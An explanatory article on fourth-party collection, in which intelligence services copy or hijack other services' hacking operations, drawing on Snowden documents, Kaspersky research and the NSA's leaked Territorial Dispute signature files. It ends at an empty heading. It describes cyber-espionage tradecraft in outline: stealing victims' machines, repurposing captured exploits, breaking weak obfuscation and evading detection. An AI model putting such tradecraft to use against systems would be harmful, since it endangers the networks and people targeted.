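# Fourth-party collection: intelligence services stealing from other intelligence services

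## What fourth-party collection is and how it works

In fourth-party collection, one intelligence service obtains intelligence by tapping, entering or copying another service's hacking operation without its consent. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign computers, has done this to China. In an article for its own staff, the NSA (2011) reported that it was collecting from a server through which Chinese hackers moved their files, and that these files sometimes included documents stolen from the United Nations. The NSA was therefore reading UN documents that the hackers had obtained by breaking into the UN's network.

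The public learned the term on 17 January 2015, when the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had taken from the agency. The digital rights group EFF (2015) quoted the magazine's description: "letting other intelligence services do the dirty work and then tapping their results". In the NSA's *'4th Party Collection' Taking Advantage of Non-Partner Computer Network Exploitation Activity* (2008), staff at the Menwith Hill listening station in England had already used the term for any method of benefiting from hacking by someone outside the Five Eyes, the alliance of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies. "Computer network exploitation" means hacking in order to spy.

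The idea is older than hacking. In *Is there fifth party collection*, an internal NSA discussion thread, a British contributor recalled that in the 1970s a station run by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, collected the encrypted messages of one country's internal security service. After GCHQ broke the cipher, it found that some of the messages contained the results of that country's eavesdropping on a neighbour.

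### How the parties are numbered

The "fourth" in fourth-party collection comes from the way the NSA counts its sources. The agency itself is the first party, and the four other members of the Five Eyes are its Second Parties. Its Third Parties are the other foreign services with which it has agreements. The NSA's *Approved SIGINT Partners and FAD FY 12 CCP Funding of Partners*, a briefing document for 2012, lists 33 countries as Third Parties, including Germany, Israel, Japan and Pakistan. In the NSA's *Chef's Choice Third Parties*, an official explained that the agency does not share information "across the board" with Third Parties, as it does with the Five Eyes, but makes an agreement with each for particular missions. According to Electrospaces (2021), a website on signals intelligence, these exchanges are strictly quid pro quo. All other foreign services are fourth parties, whose information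 the agency can get only by stealing it.

That scheme does not quite match how the staff used the term. South Korea is on the 2012 list of Third Parties, yet the employee who gave the fullest answer in the discussion thread described the NSA's collection from South Korean hackers as fourth-party. Techdirt's *Snowden Documents Show NSA Can't Keep Its Eyes On Its Own Papers* (2015) likewise concluded from *Der Spiegel*'s reporting that allies outside the Five Eyes were not immune. In practice, collection from an operation run by anyone outside the Five Eyes counts as fourth-party when the operation's owner has not agreed to share it. The owner need not be a state. According to Parsons's *NSA Summaries*, a catalogue of the published Snowden documents, the NSA's category includes rival agencies, criminals and even spouses who spy on each other.

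Security researchers often number the parties differently. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu (2017) wrote the most developed public account of the practice, *Walking in your enemy's shadow*, while they worked for the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. They define second-party collection as whatever any partner service hands over, and third-party collection as what an agency gets through companies, such as internet providers, social media platforms and advertising networks, whether or not the companies know. They concede that insiders may object to these labels. Their fourth party is the same as the NSA's, so the difference matters only for the term "third party", which means a foreign government's service in NSA documents but something like a telephone company in their paper.

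In fifth-party collection, an agency taps a second service that is itself tapping a third, and so receives what the third has gathered. The GCHQ contributor thought he had seen a case, since some of the neighbour's messages revealed whom the neighbour was listening to at home. The NSA employee described another, in which some of the North Koreans on whose computers South Korea had placed implants (malicious software that stays on a machine to spy on it over time) were themselves part of North Korea's hacking programme. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu regard fifth-party collection as luck that no agency could plan on. The NSA had no separate label for these cases, and its staff filed them under fourth-party collection too.

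### The path of stolen data

Most hacking operations of this kind share a basic layout, which explains why they leak. Suppose one intelligence service, the rival, wants a foreign ministry's files, and another, the collector, hopes to copy them from the rival.

The rival first installs an implant on a computer in the ministry. The implant gathers files, disguises or encrypts them, and sends them over the internet to a command-and-control server, which also sends it orders. If the implant accepts orders without checking who sent them, the collector can use it to reach the ministry's computer directly. The collector can also copy the files in transit if it has access to a cable or router on the route, or to a company that runs part of it.

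To keep anyone from tracing that first server back to its headquarters, the rival often puts a chain of further servers behind it, spread over several countries and hosting companies. Each server holds only the address of the next. The Five Eyes do this too. *NSA/GCHQ/CSEC Infecting Innocent Computers Worldwide* (Schneier, 2014) describes their "operational relay boxes", computers belonging to uninvolved people that the agencies infect and place between themselves and a target. Such a chain is a good defence against the police, but it may be worse than none against a collector with taps in many countries, because every extra hop sends the files over another stretch of network that may be tapped.

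At the far end, the rival's operators log in to fetch the files, leave new orders and keep the equipment running. A computer that stores their tools, or holds stolen files on the way home, is called a staging server. A collector inside a relay sees whatever passes through it, while one inside a staging server may find software the rival has not used yet. A collector can get the most from the rival's own network, where files from every target end up.

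Guerrero-Saade and Raiu found that professional hackers often guard their command-and-control servers poorly, in many cases monitoring them no better than ordinary servers. Running many servers is tedious and hard to automate, governments demand more operations without giving more staff or time, and skill at breaking into computers does not make someone good at protecting them.

Operators with less money take shortcuts that expose them further. Some hide among the customers of large cloud companies and free internet services, where a big agency may already have access through the company. The Menwith Hill staff came across Kurdish operatives whose spying software emailed its reports to accounts that included Gmail addresses.

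### The four modes

The NSA's *Fourth Party Opportunities* (2015) divides fourth-party collection into four modes: passive acquisition, active acquisition, victim stealing or sharing, and repurposing. The 26-slide deck was made some time after May 2011 in Tailored Access Operations, the agency's hacking unit.

**Passive acquisition**, or passive collection, is the copying of a rival's traffic as it crosses a network. The collector receives what the rival receives, with little extra effort if it already has taps on international cables, though few services do. The copying carries almost no risk of discovery, since the collector touches none of the rival's machines and the files arrive as usual. The stolen files are usually encrypted, but Guerrero-Saade and Raiu argue that this protects them less than one would think. The rival has to store the key somewhere, perhaps on an automated system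 or one of the exposed servers, so a collector who cannot break the cipher can attack the machine that holds the key.

**Active acquisition**, or active collection, means breaking into the rival's servers. The collector can then copy files, record what the operators do when they log in, take their tools, and mark the stolen documents to trace where they go. How hard this is depends on what the collector already has. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu imagine an agency asking whether it has an exploit (code that uses a software flaw to gain access) that works on the server, a suitable implant, or a password it picked up elsewhere, and whether a company or an ally can let it in. If the answers are mostly no, they expect even a rich agency to drop all but the most valuable targets. Active collection also leaves an implant, which is foreign software, on a computer that the rival uses every day. That may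 be one reason why, as Parsons describes the slides, the NSA kept up active operations only until passive collection was enough.

**Victim stealing** extends the collector's access from the rival's servers to the computer that the rival compromised. The slides, as quoted in Vice's *How the NSA Hijacks Hacker Botnets for Spying*, describe weaknesses in foreign implants that let the agency "either take control of the implant or replace it with our own". The collector can then choose which files to take, instead of depending on the rival's choices, and can shut the rival out. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu had seen advanced implants remove other attackers' software from the computers of religious figures under constant attack by hostile governments. The owners were probably unaware of either side. Initial access takes little effort when the rival's implant does not properly check who is sending it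 commands, but the rival may notice that it has lost a source.

To avoid that, a collector can share the victim and leave the rival's implant where it is. But a clumsy rival sooner or later attracts investigators, who will find every implant on the machine, including the well-hidden ones. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu recall a computer in the Middle East, nicknamed the "Magnet of Threats", that held implants from six advanced groups at once. The investigation of that machine first exposed the Equation Group, one of the most capable hacking groups then known.

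**Repurposing** is the use of a rival's captured tools in one's own operations, which saves development time. The most valuable tool to capture is a zero-day exploit, which relies on a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. It is most useful right away, before the maker fixes the flaw. A service can also capture tools without a break-in. An NSA employee wrote of another actor's zero-day that "we got the 0 day out of passive", meaning from tapped traffic, and called it a big win. Whole implant systems are harder to reuse. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu thought the code leaked from HackingTeam, an Italian seller of spyware, might be too intricate for attackers to set up in full.

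The main risk in repurposing is that the rival, or a researcher, sees the tool somewhere unexpected and works out that somebody has copied it. The more likely outcome is that observers blame the rival. Thinkst's *If the NSA has been hacking everything* (2015) pointed out soon after the slides were published that an attack using one country's malware and habits could be the NSA's work. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu agree that this is possible, and that a collector with both stolen tools and stolen servers could forge a convincing signature, the set of traces by which analysts recognise a group. But they call this an extreme outlier and warn against treating every attack as a false flag. They suspect that lawyers at agencies of this rank would prevent much of it.

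### Why services do it, and why they hold back

Fourth-party collection is attractive partly because a rival has already worked out whom to spy on. An agency new to a foreign ministry's network does not know which of a thousand computers matter, and finding out usually takes waves of deceptive emails and a lot of searching that might be detected. A rival that has been in the network for years, and whose analysts know the region, already knows which ones matter. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu call this "tasking-by-proxy". The Intercept (2015) published an internal report that gives a rough measure of the benefit. Canadian and Menwith Hill staff had found a stream of emails that hackers were stealing from diplomats, rights activists and journalists, and nearly half of the traffic matched the categories that the agencies were already looking for. The hackers had also labelled each item by victim.

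Sometimes the rival also has access that the collector lacks. The employee who described the South Korean case wrote that the NSA's own access to North Korea was then "next to nothing", and that some of the work on the South Koreans' operation later helped the agency gain access on its own. The Menwith Hill staff made a similar argument for the Kurdish operation, whose software recorded passwords and documents that ordinary interception might never have caught.

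Fourth-party collection also lets an agency learn about the rival itself. Canada's signals intelligence agency, then known as CSEC, presented a team for this work to an NSA conference in *Pay Attention to that man behind the curtain* (2010). According to the slides, published in 2015, the team's mandate included discovering unknown hackers on computers CSEC was already spying on, pursuing known ones by hacking them, and checking the security of CSEC's own operations. An agency that can see into a rival's staging server knows which tools the rival is about to use, and could warn the intended victims. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu doubt that it often would, because a warning might reveal the access, and an agency that prizes collection over defence will let the attack go ahead. Still, collection and defence can help each other. The UN collection began when NSA analysts were examining malicious files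 aimed at users in the US Defense Department.

The drawback of fourth-party collection is that the collector depends on a service it does not control. The NSA employee wrote that the agency stepped up its own efforts against North Korea once the South Korean material proved useful, because it was unwise to leave the agency's work to "an untrusted actor". The employee did not elaborate, but the rival chooses the targets, can stop at any time, and could feed the collector false documents if it noticed the tap. These risks are a reason to use a rival's operation as a way in and then replace it, as the NSA did here.

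A collector also puts its own tools at risk, because a rival may find them on its server and copy them for its own use. Many services look for such tools. *King of the hill* (2020), a conference paper on how spies deal with each other on the same machine, describes attackers who build antivirus-like checks into their malware to detect other intruders. The leaked NSA tools known as Territorial Dispute perform this kind of check. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu expect a careful collector to carry similar checks into a rival's server, since the collector could itself be a victim of fourth-party collection. Active collection, victim stealing and repurposing all carry the risk of losing tools. Passive collection largely avoids it, so a service with enough cable taps has much less reason to hold back than one without.

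### The kinds of evidence and how each is biased

Nearly all of the public's inside knowledge of fourth-party collection comes from leaked documents of the NSA and its partners. The documents are candid because they were written for colleagues, but they are old, and the dated ones used above are from 2008 to 2011. They mainly describe the NSA and its closest allies, which makes the NSA look more unusual than it may be. They are also a selection. Parsons, who advised journalists on the Snowden material, writes that some very interesting documents were never published because publication would have harmed national security. Staff newsletters are also written to celebrate successes. Leaked hacking tools are harder to embellish because anyone can examine the code, but they seldom show how their owner used them.

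Press accounts cover more recent events, but they usually rely on anonymous officials, who may want to embarrass a foreign service, justify a ban on a company's products or advertise their own side's skill. For instance, officials told newspapers that Israeli spies had entered Kaspersky's network and watched Russian hackers use it to search for American secrets. The story may well be true, but hardly anyone outside the governments concerned can check it.

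Security researchers publish technical details that others can check, but they see only what leaves traces. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu say they cannot observe passive collection. They once followed a very advanced implant that emailed stolen data through a company's server in Chile, and found that the server was well secured and would not have passed the messages on. They could not tell whether someone had tampered with it earlier and left no sign, or whether the attackers were reading the messages off the cable before they arrived. Traces can also mislead researchers, because an unexplained implant on a spy's server may belong to a rival state or to an overzealous security company that wanted to watch. So a count of known cases will miss most passive collection and may include a few intrusions that no state carried out.

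When one state's tool turns up in another's operations, analysts can often establish the reuse easily by comparing code. Finding out how the second state got the tool is much harder, because the code will usually look the same whether that state broke into a staging server, captured the tool during an attack on its own computers, found it in a public leak or paid an insider.

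## What the NSA's own documents describe

The earliest dated hacking case in the published NSA documents comes from Beijing in 2006. MUSKETEER, a team in the NSA's Special Deployments Division, had gone there with the Special Collection Service, a joint CIA and NSA group that listens from inside American embassies, to find out which wireless networks were within reach. These included the networks of the Indian, Singaporean, Pakistani, Colombian and Mongolian embassies. *The Wizards of OZ II* (2006), the team's article of 28 August for the agency's staff newsletter, SIDtoday, reports that the team then noticed from the Indian embassy's traffic that somebody had broken into several of its computers. The intruder was sending about ten sensitive diplomatic documents a day, often Office files or PDFs, through hidden channels to machines on the public internet.

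The team worked out how the hackers moved the files and set up lasting collection. By the team's account, the NSA would not otherwise have obtained these documents, because India encrypted the embassy's outgoing communications so heavily. The hackers took the files from the embassy's computers, where the files were presumably unencrypted, and sent them by a route that the NSA could read without breaking India's encryption.

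The team was less sure of the culprit than its opening lines suggest. Those lines state that the Chinese were extracting the files, but further down the team wrote of "possibly Chinese Government-sponsored entities". The NSA's Threat Operations Center (NTOC), which tracks foreign hackers, confirmed that the activity fitted China's usual way of working, though this does not identify a particular unit. NTOC also used the findings to locate the same kind of intrusion in several other places, so the embassy operation helped the NSA's defenders as well as its analysts of Indian diplomacy.

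The collection of United Nations documents began with NTOC's defenders. In July 2009, NTOC staff at Fort Meade, the NSA's headquarters, were studying malicious files that led them to the internet address of a command-and-control server. They linked the server to a series of intrusions by hackers in Asia that the NSA called BYZANTINE RAPTOR. Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA's hacking unit, then obtained lasting collection from the server. NTOC staff in Hawaii described the operation in the NSA newsletter on 26 April 2011 but did not explain how TAO did this. TAO probably broke into the server, since hacking is its job, but it could also have arranged for taps to copy the server's traffic.

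NSA staff in Hawaii could now see both the hackers' orders to their implants in the UN network and the files coming back. These went into PINWALE, an NSA database of raw intercepted traffic, and the staff alerted the analysts who follow the UN whenever new documents arrived. By the time of the article, those analysts had issued three intelligence reports from the material, all on prominent current events. That is a small number for lasting access to a server, and the Hawaii staff wrote that stolen documents turned up only occasionally. The NSA had been trying since at least 2003 to make its defensive and offensive halves work together, and the Hawaii staff presented the UN server as proof that the effort was succeeding.

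*Der Spiegel*'s retelling was a little more dramatic. The passage Techdirt quoted described a data breach affecting Defense Department workers, whereas the Hawaii staff mentioned only malicious files aimed at them.

### Decrypting other hackers' traffic

Most hackers disguise or encrypt what they steal, so an agency that copies their traffic must also decode it. At the NSA, a branch called TRANSGRESSION did much of this decoding. According to the NSA slide deck *TRANSGRESSION Overview for Pod58* (7 February 2010), the branch's original task was to discover, understand and exploit foreign hacking tools. By then it was becoming a codebreaking service for network defence, fourth-party collection and the agency's cyber operations.

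The branch had staff leading the work on each of its main subjects, which had covernames. BYZANTINE HADES stood for hackers based in China, VOYEUR for Iran and MAKERSMARK for Russia. Its list also included SNOWGLOBE, which belonged to a partner. EFF's index of the published documents describes the SNOWGLOBE file as about a "French Government Trojan". France and the United States were both members of SIGINT Seniors Europe, a group of signals intelligence agencies, but according to the TRANSGRESSION slides, the branch's work included processing and decrypting SNOWGLOBE traffic that the NSA had collected passively.

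The slides also show how other states' hackers hid their stolen files, and some of the methods were weak. BYZANTINE RAPTOR used base64, a standard way of writing any file with 64 ordinary characters, but shuffled the order of the characters. This makes the text unreadable at first sight but gives no protection once an analyst has worked out the new order. ADJUTANT VENTURE used a fixed key, so anyone who recovered it once could read everything the group sent with it. RAPTOR ROLEX took its key from the header of each message, so anyone who understood the method and copied the message could open it.

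Some hackers used stronger encryption. WIDOWKEY combined three layers. The first was trivial, a single byte that the software mixed into every byte of the file (there are only 256 possibilities to try), and the second was a fixed mask, but the third was triple DES, a serious commercial cipher. Others used SSH or SSL/TLS, the ordinary encryption of remote logins and websites. The slides list these as things the branch had to deal with, but don't show that it could always break them. On the whole, the slides support Guerrero-Saade and Raiu's argument that encryption protects stolen files less than one would expect. Several of these systems relied on keeping the software's design secret, and the NSA could learn the design from a captured copy.

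The branch ran more than 50 daily searches in XKEYSCORE, the NSA's system for sifting intercepted traffic. It also drew on TAO's break-ins, US Cyber Command, the FBI, and the investigative services of the Air Force and Navy. An American victim's report to the police could therefore help the NSA read what the same hackers stole from victims abroad.

INTOLERANT was the agencies' name for the hackers whose stolen, labelled emails the Canadian and Menwith Hill staff found so useful. The group used the most elaborate disguise in the documents. The Intercept published the document about it in February 2015 and dated it to 2010, though according to Parsons someone last changed the page in October 2012. A passage that a reader posted beneath Schneier's (2015) *NSA Using Hacker Research and Results* explains the method. The hackers' software cut each email into pieces, obscured each piece, gave it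 a false sender's address and sent it to a different destination. The choice of destinations spread the pieces over separate channels of one satellite signal, where heavy ordinary traffic hid them. The Canadian agency, GCHQ, Menwith Hill and NSA headquarters had to work together to turn the pieces back into readable emails.

The hackers presumably collected the pieces from the satellite signal too, since they had chosen the destinations based on which channels those led to. If so, they had made their operation easy to tap, because anyone with a suitable dish can record a satellite's signal across the wide area it covers.

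The agencies never identified INTOLERANT, but they believed a state was behind it. The hackers' labels for their victims included Indian diplomats and the Indian navy, Central Asian diplomats, the European Union's special representative to Afghanistan, Chinese human rights defenders, Uighur activists and the Tibetan government in exile. Parsons, who summarised the document, noted that American and British officials had an interest in warning the Indian and European officials, with whom their own governments dealt. He found no mention of warning the activists or journalists.

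Menwith Hill's first published case, in the newsletter of 7 January 2008, was the much smaller Kurdish operation. The Kurdistan Democratic Party had installed spying software in internet cafés in Iraq to target people with links to the Kurdistan Regional Government. It had also compromised at least one computer in Iraq's foreign ministry, which a large agency would want to read. The party's tools were simple, and the NSA needed only to collect the party's email to benefit from this access.

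### From copying files to taking over machines

TAO had a team for this work by 2011. Its slide deck *Fourth Party Opportunities*, subtitled "I drink your milkshake", is the only published document that describes the whole practice, including its four modes. The team defined its business as using its hacks of other hackers to "provide foreign intelligence from foreign CNE victims", meaning the targets those hackers had compromised through computer network exploitation (CNE).

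The workflow, as Parsons summarised it, starts with passive collection. Analysts in a branch like TRANSGRESSION then decrypt the files or remove their disguise, and the results go into databases that other analysts can search. The examples include successful operations against Iranian implants, along with cases of victim stealing and repurposing. When the team made the slides, it was also building a screen that displayed the victims of foreign hackers, with technical details of their computers, partly to help analysts find hackers they did not yet know about. The need for such a screen suggests that the agency was tracking more than a handful of these victims.

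The slide deck *BYZANTINE HADES: An Evolution of Collection* describes the pursuit of one subgroup of the Chinese hackers, BYZANTINE CANDOR, which went after the Defense Department, economic and commodities information, and current events. The hackers got in with deceptive emails and stole more than 2,500 files from two defence contractors. According to Parsons, fourth-party collection under the covername ARROWECLIPSE exposed the group's equipment. TAO then identified and broke into a series of physical computers and virtual machines (simulated computers running inside real ones). It attributed one virtual machine to the Chinese army and believed it belonged to the head of the hacking team.

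From that machine TAO learned which targets the group planned to attack next, and enough about the probable team leader to draw up a profile of him. It also obtained data stolen from victims, the source code of the group's software and new tools. An agency with the source code can look for weaknesses in the implants and recognise the implants elsewhere, and a list of future targets lets it prepare defences. The access also let the NSA compare the hackers' working habits with its own, which were different, according to the slides.

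In the documents, criminals' networks are another source of victims. DEFIANTWARRIOR, described in a deck of 24 May 2010, was a programme for using botnets, large groups of infected computers that criminals control remotely. When the FBI took over a botnet, it quarantined the infected machines in the United States, while those abroad went to TAO. The NSA also stole machines directly with a technique called man-on-the-side, in which it watched an infected computer's traffic and inserted a false reply, so that the computer reported to an NSA server instead of the criminals'. TAO could use the machines to spy or to launch throwaway attacks that nobody could trace to it. According to the slides, the automated systems broke easily and operators had to avoid being identified as a state actor. This is victim stealing as TAO used the term, although it doesn't yield another service's secrets.

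TAO also had to get its own stolen data home without exposing itself to the same treatment. *Der Spiegel*, as quoted by Techdirt, explained that TAO's implants sent their files towards an uninvolved computer, the "Scapegoat Target", and the NSA's taps copied the files on the way. Anyone investigating would find a trail leading to somebody else. The same method might explain the well-secured server in Chile where Guerrero-Saade and Raiu lost the trail of an advanced implant. Another service with a tap on the same route could also copy the traffic, but it would have to break the NSA's encryption, which was probably stronger than a shuffled alphabet.

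### South Korea, a captured zero-day and the 1970s

The NSA thread on fifth-party collection comes from Round Table, an internal question-and-answer site. It is undated, but it is the most candid of the documents because colleagues were discussing their work with each other.

The South Korean case in that thread was a project from the year before. In the Beijing case the NSA had found the hackers by chance, but here it deliberately sought out an intelligence partner's operation, because South Korea was putting great effort into spying on North Korea. The NSA got into the South Korean hacking programme and copied the North Korean officials' data from the points where the programme's implants sent their files. The employee said the agency had not cared much about South Korea itself, though that changed somewhat when the South Koreans "started targeting us a bit more".

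By the employee's account, the NSA stepped up its own work against North Korea rather than depend on the South Koreans, and got in. Schneier (2015), in *New NSA Documents on Offensive Cyberoperations*, noted on 19 January, two days after the thread came out, that the *New York Times* was reporting that the NSA had infiltrated North Korea's networks. That report supports the employee's claim that the NSA got in, but it does not confirm the part about the South Koreans.

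The account of the captured zero-day comes from the same answer. While working against one hacking group, the NSA saw that another group was having great success against the same target with an exploit it had written. An exploit has to travel over the network to reach its victim, so the NSA could find the working code in recorded traffic. The employee did not reveal who wrote the exploit or whom the NSA used it against, citing the secrecy of the case, parts of which were probably closed even to the Five Eyes partners who could read the thread.

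The agency had an even easier way to collect other people's malware. Under a project called CAMBERDADA, it read emails that people sent to antivirus companies to report suspicious files, and so received about ten new files a day. The project's slides, which The Intercept published in June 2015, suggest that TAO could repurpose the malware and check whether Kaspersky's antivirus program already recognised it. A slide headed "More Targets!" lists antivirus companies in countries including Russia, China, Israel, India, France and Germany. Someone who reported a suspicious file could thus unknowingly give the NSA a foreign service's implant, although much of what the agency collected must have been ordinary criminal software.

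The GCHQ contributor to the thread pointed out that "4th Party" had been a term in communications interception, used mainly by codebreakers, long before anyone hacked computers to spy. In the contributor's 1970s example, some of the traffic that one country had intercepted from its neighbour was still in the neighbour's own cipher. A British codebreaker with no station near the neighbour could therefore work on its encrypted traffic because another service had recorded it, which explains why codebreakers needed the term. The contributor was writing from memory and named neither country.

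### Canada's search for other spies on its targets

The NSA and its partners repeatedly found other intelligence services on the computers they broke into. In a June 2010 presentation, the Canadian agency CSEC (now CSE) gave two reasons for having a team for this work. Its hackers often came across foreign and friendly implants but did not pursue their owners beyond the infected machine, and the analysts who write intelligence reports needed to hear about such finds.

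The team's tool was REPLICANTFARM, which is described in slides from the same agency, CSE (2015), that *Der Spiegel* published in January of that year. The Canadians spied with an implant called WARRIORPRIDE, which GCHQ used under the name DAREDEVIL and which New Zealand's agency also had. It had separate plug-in modules for surveying the infected computer, finding foreign implants and rootkits (software that hides an intruder's presence), and monitoring network traffic. All the modules reported in a standard format. REPLICANTFARM compared these reports, as they arrived from live operations, with what the agency knew about particular hacking groups, their implants and the traces they leave on a computer. It raised an alert when something matched.

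Every computer the Canadians already spied on became a sensor for other states' hackers, so they did not need a separate operation to find them. But the system depended on known traces, so it would work best on groups that somebody had already studied. It also detected allies' tools. Parsons's *CSE Covernames/Programs and Suggested Use/Implementation* records that REPLICANTFARM detected a GCHQ implant called BLACKINGANGEL as part of "deconfliction", the process by which allies avoid interfering with each other's operations. The NSA's Territorial Dispute set included signatures for a similar purpose.

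*Hackers Are Humans Too*, a CSE presentation, describes how a Canadian group studied MAKERSMARK, the Russian hackers. After finding an implant, the group aimed to attribute the intrusion and then to learn about the operators, their management and what their superiors wanted from them. It worked passively, by collecting traffic from the servers and other equipment the Russians used. The presenter stressed that the group's purpose was foreign intelligence, not the protection of Canadian systems. The group was interested in the Russian service itself, whatever the service was stealing.

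### How much weight the documents can bear

These documents are very likely genuine, because units with different jobs mention the same operations in passing and agree with each other. For example, BYZANTINE RAPTOR appears in the Hawaii newsletter article as the group on the UN server, in TAO's deck, and in the TRANSGRESSION slides, which record how the group disguised its data. A forger would have had to keep such details consistent across many documents. The documents are good evidence that the NSA and its partners used fourth-party collection against China, Iran, South Korea and others, and that by about 2010 they had staff and software for it.

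The documents are much weaker evidence of how well it worked. The Beijing team ended its article by announcing that it had come, conquered and gone home. None of the documents describes a failure, such as a rival discovering the tap or feeding it false papers, or a month in which the collection produced nothing, though such things must have happened. The closest anyone comes to admitting a risk is the employee's distrust of the South Koreans, and the closest thing to a measure of the yield is the Hawaii staff's three reports. Nobody gives a total for the agency or compares the results with what the same effort would have produced elsewhere.

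Snowden's own interests also shaped the evidence. He had sorted the documents into rough folders on subjects that concerned him, including TAO's hacking and the agency's cable taps. *Der Spiegel* alone received several tens of thousands of documents, while about 1,200 are public. Because he gathered the archive with the NSA's hacking in mind, it contains a good deal about hacking other hackers, and it cannot show how much of the agency's work this was. The most sensitive cases are probably missing, because the employee who mentioned the zero-day would not describe it fully even to cleared colleagues.

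Every document comes from one alliance, so they don't show how often China or Russia collected from the NSA. The newest date from the spring of 2013, when Snowden left, and the fourth-party cases fall between 2006 and about 2012. Much of the collection they describe relied on intercepting traffic from cables, satellites and wireless networks. Encryption has spread widely since then, so this passive collection may well be harder now than when TRANSGRESSION was decoding data scrambled with shuffled alphabets. Encryption would hinder breaking into a rival's servers less, because the files have to be readable somewhere.

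### What has come out since 2015

Most of the documents on fourth-party collection appeared within three weeks in early 2015. *Der Spiegel* released 199 pages on 17 January, according to Schneier, and *The Intercept* added the INTOLERANT document on 4 February.

The Indian embassy case took four more years to become public. Schneier (2016), in *More NSA Documents from the Snowden Archive*, reported in May that The Intercept had begun to publish SIDtoday from its first issue, starting with 166 articles from 2003. The Intercept worked forward roughly in date order and had reached 2006 by 29 May 2019, when the Beijing article came out. It seems to have gone no further, as the catalogue that Parsons updated in January 2023 lists nothing published after 2019. The resulting gap covers the period when fourth-party collection was growing fastest. Articles from 2007 onwards, such as those about the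 Kurdish operation and the UN, have been published only individually, and there may be others like them among the unpublished issues.

Since December 2025 an anonymous collective called Libroot has been rereading the published documents for details others had missed. None of the ten analyses it had posted by 20 November 2026 is mainly about fourth-party collection, but some bear on it. In April 2026 Libroot pointed out that screenshots in an old NSA presentation show a search for encryption keys from routers of the UN's mission in Iraq. It concluded that the NSA held the full configuration of at least eleven of those routers. The agency evidently had its own ways into UN networks, so the Chinese server was one of several sources, not a substitute for access the NSA lacked.

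In its first posting, Libroot found evidence in a 2009 presentation that the NSA had hacked Norinco, a Chinese state arms manufacturer. In another, it identified some 20 more telecommunications companies, on three continents, that the NSA or GCHQ appeared to have compromised. An agency with access to such a company can copy files stolen by a rival service as they cross the company's network, so passive collection may have reached further than the 2015 reporting indicated.

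Libroot also found that whoever prepared two of The Intercept's documents had deleted entire sections about intelligence sites inside the United States without marking the gaps. A published document may therefore be incomplete even if it has no blacked-out lines. Several other fragments were on The Intercept's servers with no article linking to them, including parts of what is probably a 2013 issue of SIDtoday.

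## The NSA's signatures for detecting other states' hackers

The Snowden documents are internal NSA accounts of hacking. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted a large collection of the agency's software tools online. After breaking into a computer, NSA operators used two files in the collection to check whether another state's hackers were already on it.

The Shadow Brokers appeared in 2016 with tools that they said came from the Equation Group, the security industry's name for a hacking group that most researchers believe is part of the NSA. SecurityWeek's *NSA Used Simple Tools to Detect Other State Actors on Hacked Devices* (2018) reported that they tried to sell the tools with little success, and many observers doubted that they wanted money. Nobody has publicly shown who they were or how they got the files. Fortune (2016) reported that at Halloween that year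 they released the internet addresses of servers that the Equation Group had supposedly compromised. Such a list is useful to any service that wants to know whether the NSA has been in its country's networks.

The two files came out on 14 April 2017, in the group's fifth release. According to Check Point Research's *A Deep Dive into DoubleFeature, Equation Group's Post-Exploitation Dashboard* (2021), a major part of the release was DanderSpritz, a set of programs that operators used to explore a Windows computer after breaking in, evade antivirus software and move on to other machines. Most experts focused on the exploits, one of which a Chinese group had somehow copied by 2014. Boldizsár Bencsáth of CrySyS Lab, a security laboratory at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, was more interested in the two files. With colleagues from the lab and from Ukatemi, a Hungarian security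 company, he spent about a year working out what they were for, and presented the results in March 2018.

### How the check worked

An NSA team called Territorial Dispute, or TeDi, wrote the files, and researchers use the same name for the files. An operator who had just gained access to a computer could run TeDi's scripts to look for "other peeps", the code's phrase for anyone else spying there. One of the files, sigs.py, contains 45 signatures, named only by number from SIG1 to SIG45. Each consists of a few traces of a hacking operation, such as a file's name, the folder where it sits, or an entry in the registry, the database where Windows and its programs keep their settings.

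The other file, drv_list.txt, lists more than 5,000 drivers. A driver is a low-level program that Windows loads to run a piece of hardware or a basic function, and malware designed to hide often installs itself as one. Each entry has a remark that the operator saw if the driver was present. Some of the drivers belong to antivirus products, and the remarks on others include "dangerous malware – seek help ASAP" and "friendly tool – seek help ASAP". The most common remark is "unknown – please pull back".

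DanderSpritz normally ran its scripts on an NSA-controlled computer and sent requests one at a time to the implant on the hacked machine. If TeDi's scripts ran the same way, the lists never reached the victim's computer. A rival watching that computer could have seen which files the NSA was looking for, but would have had to steal from the NSA's side to get the whole list.

The operators knew very little about what they were looking for. "They don't know what any of the things are," a former intelligence official said in The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How the NSA Tracks Other Countries’ Hackers* (March 2018). He gave the example of SIG8, which detects Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. Only a small group in the US government knew about the Stuxnet operation, and naming the malware in the signature would have revealed the secret to every operator who ran the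 script.

Malware often borrows the names of ordinary system files to escape notice, so checking for names raises false alarms. Like Canada's REPLICANTFARM, it also misses whatever nobody has catalogued. *King of the hill*, by Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, reports that some of the "unknown" drivers belonged to common utilities for burning CDs or mounting disk images. Guerrero-Saade thinks programs like these led operators to withdraw from computers they had successfully infected. He also credits this caution with helping the Equation Group to work from about 1996 for nearly two decades without being exposed.

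Antivirus companies also watch how programs behave, which can reveal malware that nobody has seen before. This requires software deep inside the operating system, which needs constant maintenance and can make the target's computer unstable, undermining the spying. Guerrero-Saade thinks this is why neither the NSA's files nor the Canadian slides show any sign of this method.

The lists also leave out tools that the NSA certainly knew. Neither file includes Regin, the security industry's name for the WARRIORPRIDE implant that Canada and GCHQ used, although the Shadow Brokers' release contained a code library that Regin also uses. The Lamberts, a family of malware that researchers have tied to the CIA, are nearly absent too. The driver list marks an early Lambert component as a friendly tool and a later one as unknown. Guerrero-Saade suspects that the agencies kept knowledge of such tools in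 separate compartments, so that one loss would not expose everything. This secrecy might have led an operator who followed the list to abandon a computer because of another American agency's implant.

### From catching thieves to avoiding neighbours

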